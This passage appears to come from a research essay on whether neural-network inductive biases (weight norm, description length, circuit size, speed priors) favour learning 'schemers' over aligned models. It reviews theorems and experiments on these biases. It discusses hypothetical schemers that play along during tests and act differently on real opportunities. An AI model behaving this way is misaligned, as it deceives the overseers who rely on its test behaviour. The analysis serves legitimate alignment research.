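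Jacot's norm also penalizes abrupt changes in a function's output, while circuit size does not. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold has a tiny circuit, but a network needs large weights to approximate the jump closely. This could matter for schemers, which must behave very differently when they see a real opportunity than when they see a convincing test. A sharp switch between the two behaviors raises the norm if the network represents the two situations almost identically, but if it represents them very differently, the switch can be gradual and the norm can stay low.

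The theorem concerns the best network of any size and doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. Jacot's norm also differs from the one that weight decay shrinks. Jacot hopes to prove a result about training by using the fact that, for these hard functions, the complexity of a sum is at most a constant times the sum of the complexities. Problems with this structure often have no bad solutions where a step-by-step method can get stuck. Jacot expects the main difficulty to be showing that gradient descent gets past saddle points, where the slope is zero although better solutions are nearby.

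### Small weights and short programs

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a tighter result for a different kind of network. It is a transformer with a single block that runs over and over until the network signals that it has finished. Each round adds one position to the text it works on, so its memory can grow without limit. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to some maximum size. For a computable function f that gives an output for every input, the smallest possible norm satisfies

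smallest (sum of |weight|^p) / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The exponent p can be any number from 1 upwards, and ordinary weight decay reduces the sum with p = 2. If all the nonzero weights have the smallest possible size, δ, the left side equals the number of nonzero weights.

The logarithm arises because a nonzero weight's position carries information, as well as its value. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a single nonzero entry can be in any of a million places, so its position takes about 20 bits to specify. Listing the nonzero weights with their positions therefore gives a program that simulates the network, using roughly log₂ n bits for each of n weights. For the other direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of nonzero weights. A fixed set of further weights runs the program, using the growing text as the tape of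 a Turing machine.

The schemer's shorter program gives it a smaller norm in principle, but the difference is tiny. If the parts both models share take a million bits, the formula predicts about 50,000 weights of the smallest size for each, with about two fewer for the schemer. The theorem guarantees only that the formula's relative error becomes small for very complex functions. A 1% error would be 500 weights, so the theorem doesn't establish that the schemer has the smaller norm.

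Musat also considers only the best network of any size and leaves open whether training finds it.

### Why the theorems point to different measures

| | Jacot | Musat |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Residual network, with separate weights for each layer | One transformer block that runs repeatedly |
| Weights | Real numbers | Multiples of δ, up to a maximum |
| Related measure | Circuit size | Description length |
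| Gap between the bounds | Up to the square of the smallest circuit | Ratio approaches 1 |
| Covers what training finds | No | No |

The main difference is whether repeating a step requires more weights. Each layer of Jacot's network runs once per input, so a step that runs ten times in a row needs ten sets of weights. Musat's network uses the same weights in every round, so running for longer doesn't increase the norm. Jacot points out that small circuits do about as well as short programs at learning from data, except when a program's running time is much greater than its length.

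A language model resembles both kinds of network. Within one forward pass, an ordinary transformer uses each layer once, as in Jacot's setting. When the model writes out its reasoning, it runs the same weights again for each new token. Musat cites proofs that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can compute anything a Turing machine can, even with weights of constant precision. A schemer that works out in writing why it should play along may therefore need few weights for the additional steps, while one that does it in a single pass may need weights in several layers. Time-bounded complexity, rather than K, is the natural measure for written reasoning because developers limit how much a model can write.

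This analogy is limited because both theorems allow the network to grow. A function that a larger network could represent with a small norm may not fit in a network of fixed size.

Weight decay is also only one possible source of inductive bias. Another is the share of random weight settings that compute a function, which is at least 2^−k if computing the function requires fixing only k bits of the weights. Musat studied whether random draws also favour short programs in looped networks, and the answer was partly negative. As a network with independently drawn weights grows, the probability of drawing a small norm goes to zero if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit. If that number stays finite, almost every network never produces any output. Musat leaves open whether the first kind of draw could still favour short programs in some other way.

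The logarithm in the theorem also means that a network can have its smallest norm where the program is shortest without there being a simple rule that turns norms into probabilities. Programs of length K can compute up to 2^K functions, but the norm grows only like K / log₂ K. If the probability of a function fell by a constant factor for each unit of norm, it would fall too slowly to offset the growing number of functions, and the probabilities would add up to infinity.

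### Which functions random networks compute

Experiments can measure inductive bias without these idealizations, but only on small tasks. None of the experiments below both varies depth, width or reasoning budget and records whether a model pursues a hidden goal, so none directly tests the comparison between schemers and aligned models.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, studied functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew weights at random 100 million times for networks with 10 layers of 40 neurons and recorded which function each network computed. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and used a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens text by finding repeated pieces.

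Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f was at most about

2^(−a × C(f) + b)

where C(f) is its Lempel-Ziv complexity and a and b are constants. The value of a determines how much a bit of simplicity is worth. If the formula held exactly and a were 1, a 40-bit lead would make a function about a trillion times as likely, whereas with a = 1/2 it would make the function only about a million times as likely. The formula also gives just an upper limit, so a function can be simple and still be rare.

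The strength of the preference for simple functions mattered a great deal. Mingard and colleagues varied it by drawing the weights from normal distributions with different standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1, the preference roughly offset the greater number of complex functions, so a random network was about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that the networks almost always computed one of those.

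They then trained both kinds of network until each got 64 of the inputs right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity did much better than the others, which tended to learn functions more complicated than the correct one. Changing the preference changed the result, which is good evidence that the preference affects what training finds. Mingard and colleagues also accurately predicted the outcome of training from the random draws and the data. Earlier work from the same line of research found similar probabilities for random draws and gradient descent. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* cites that work as evidence that the path of training matters little.

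### Which kind of simplicity?

Mingard and colleagues call their measure a proxy for Kolmogorov complexity, which Sterkenburg criticizes. He agrees it is interesting that networks behave as if they preferred what a popular compression algorithm can shorten. But every learning method we can run has some bias, which we can describe as a preference for short descriptions under some scheme, so he thinks calling this one a proxy for a universal preference for simplicity adds little. He would rather ask which kinds of data the bias suits.

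I think the criticism is decisive against the argument about schemers. That argument depends on K ignoring how long the extra reasoning takes. Lempel-Ziv compression differs from K because it only finds repetition. It can't shorten the digits of π much, although a short program generates them. A bias towards functions with repetitive outputs therefore gives little reason to expect a bias towards functions whose short programs take a long time to run.

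The experiment couldn't have found such a bias anyway. Any function of seven bits can be computed by looking up its output in a table of 128 entries, so no such function requires much computation.

Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, which makes it harder to say which one networks follow. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), an earlier version of the study, includes measurements with entropy, which depends only on how evenly the outputs divide into zeros and ones, and with "Boolean complexity". *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) defines Boolean complexity as the number of operations in a short formula that joins AND expressions with OR. By all these measures, a constant function is simple and most functions are complex.

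To find out which measure trained networks follow, we need functions that are simple by some measures and complex by others. One example is the function that checks whether seven bits contain an odd number of ones. Its program is short, and 24 NAND gates are enough to compute it. Written as an OR of ANDs, however, it needs 64 AND expressions, and its entropy is as high as possible because exactly half of its outputs are ones.

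### Simpler features first

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested whether description length predicts what trained networks learn. The task was to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. Besides the digit's shape, each image had a colour that partly gave away the answer, and a small watermark that revealed more but required memorizing many patterns. Marty and colleagues compared the networks with an ideal learner that minimizes

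L + N × D

L is the length of the model's description in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of bits per example that the model loses by predicting imperfectly. When N is small, L matters most, so the ideal learner uses the simplest clue. As N grows, it switches to more complicated clues that predict better, and the networks went through the same sequence.

Under this formula, a schemer that predicts exactly as well as an aligned model keeps its 40-bit lead however much data there is, because D is the same for both. But if the schemer's extra reasoning takes capacity away from the task and makes its predictions worse by a millionth of a bit per example, the ideal learner would switch to the aligned model after 40 million examples, which is very little data for a language model.

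However, Marty and colleagues estimate L with prequential coding, which encodes each example using a model trained on the earlier ones, so L isn't quite Kolmogorov complexity here. A description is short if the learner picks up the pattern quickly. This makes the theory useful for predicting what a network will learn, but it doesn't show that ease of learning coincides with a short program or a small circuit.

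### Simple functions that are hard to learn

A parity function outputs whether an odd number of bits in a secret subset are ones. Parity functions separate these ideas clearly because partly correct guesses about the subset give gradient descent almost no signal. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained small transformers and simpler feed-forward networks on parity functions whose subset contained half of the input bits.

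With 18 input bits, the subset contains 9 of them, so there are 48,620 possible subsets and specifying the right one takes about 16 bits. A circuit for the function needs 32 NAND gates and a depth of 12. The function is extremely simple by description length, Levin complexity, circuit size or circuit depth. Trying every subset on 40 examples would take fewer than 2 million checks and almost certainly find the right one.

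The transformers performed much worse. The table shows their accuracy when trained for a fixed 10,000 updates, and when the number of updates grew with the data so that each example appeared about 320 times. Guessing gives 50%.

| Training examples | Fixed budget: training | Fixed budget: test | Growing budget: training | Growing budget: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
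| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

With 2,400 examples and a fixed budget, the transformers memorized the answers. With 80,000, they learned the training data only with ten times as many updates. When every batch was new, they trained on 2.56 million examples in 10,000 updates and did no better than chance. But the feed-forward networks reliably learned parities of up to 22 bits with 80,000 examples and the fixed budget. The two types of network also differed in size and in some training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

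Training favors the simple function when it can find that function. With 16 input bits, both types of network generalized perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, although memorizing the examples would have fitted the training data equally well. So simplicity seems to influence which solution training produces among those it can reach, but it doesn't ensure that training reaches the simplest one.

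The order of the data mattered too. Transformers did best when Paren trained them on a tenth of the examples for the first 90% of the updates and on all the examples afterwards. The function was the same throughout, so its complexity was too, by every measure. If the order of the data can make this much difference for a function with 32 gates, we can't assume it makes none for schemers.

An easier clue can also keep a network from learning a better one. In another experiment, Paren gave the networks five simple clues that were each right 60% of the time and one parity that was always right. Transformers that saw new data in every batch often failed to learn the parity when it was large, even after 100,000 updates. Similarly, a model could settle on rules of thumb that usually score well and never develop the reasoning of a schemer or a full understanding of what its developers want.

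Sensitivity may explain these difficulties better than program length or circuit size. Flipping any bit in the secret subset flips a parity function's output, and Belrose expects random networks to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do. A schemer that behaves well unless it sees a rare sign is much less sensitive than a parity function, because most changes to its input don't affect its behaviour. The parity results therefore don't show that schemers would be equally hard to learn.

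### Double descent and colliding spheres

Hubinger argues in *Musings on the Speed Prior* that a preference for little computation would make models worse, in which case it would be unlikely to survive in practice. The argument is based on double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak when the network is just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. Hubinger treats a network's size as a proxy for its running time, since larger networks do more computation. The fastest network that fits the data is then the smallest one that can, which is the size at which the error peaks.

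A commenter replied that these experiments vary a network's width, while networks of the same depth all take about the same time to run. Hubinger also answers by using depth to measure speed, since networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. This answer works for circuit depth but not for circuit size, because a wider network contains more gates.

I think the argument also fails for circuit size, because the size of a network is different from the circuit size of the function it learns. A very wide network can compute a function that needs few gates and leave the rest of its capacity unused. At the peak of double descent, the network can barely fit the data, so few solutions are available and inductive bias has little effect. This is a reason to avoid networks that are only just large enough, which is compatible with preferring small circuits inside large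 networks. Mingard and colleagues note that double descent also occurs in kernel methods, a simpler family of learning algorithms, so it probably has more to do with how many functions a model can fit than with speed.

Hubinger's example of spheres bouncing in a cube avoids this problem because it compares two functions. One checks every pair of spheres for collisions, and the other checks only neighbours and fails once the spheres mix. With 1,000 spheres, checking every pair takes 499,500 comparisons per time step. If each sphere has 10 neighbours, checking only those takes about 5,000. A circuit that checks every pair needs a copy of the collision rule for each pair, so circuit size strongly favours the function that fails. *Musings on the Speed Prior* counters that even this function should handle collisions in new places, as long as they are between neighbours.

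Whether a real network would make this mistake depends on its architecture. A transformer that represents each sphere as a token compares all pairs of tokens in every layer, using the same weights for each pair. It could apply one collision rule to every pair without extra weights, and might need extra weights to limit the rule to neighbours. A plain feed-forward network has separate weights for each input and would need to learn the rule again for each pair. On this task, the number of weights needed would behave like program length for the transformer and like circuit size for the feed-forward network.

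Which measure is the better guide also depends on the data. Hubinger points out that the basic equations of particle physics fit on a page but take an enormous amount of computation to simulate, which supports description length as a guide to physics. Brains, however, evolved under pressure to save energy, and slow serial computation uses a lot of it. A learner biased towards fast algorithms might therefore predict people better than one biased only towards short programs.
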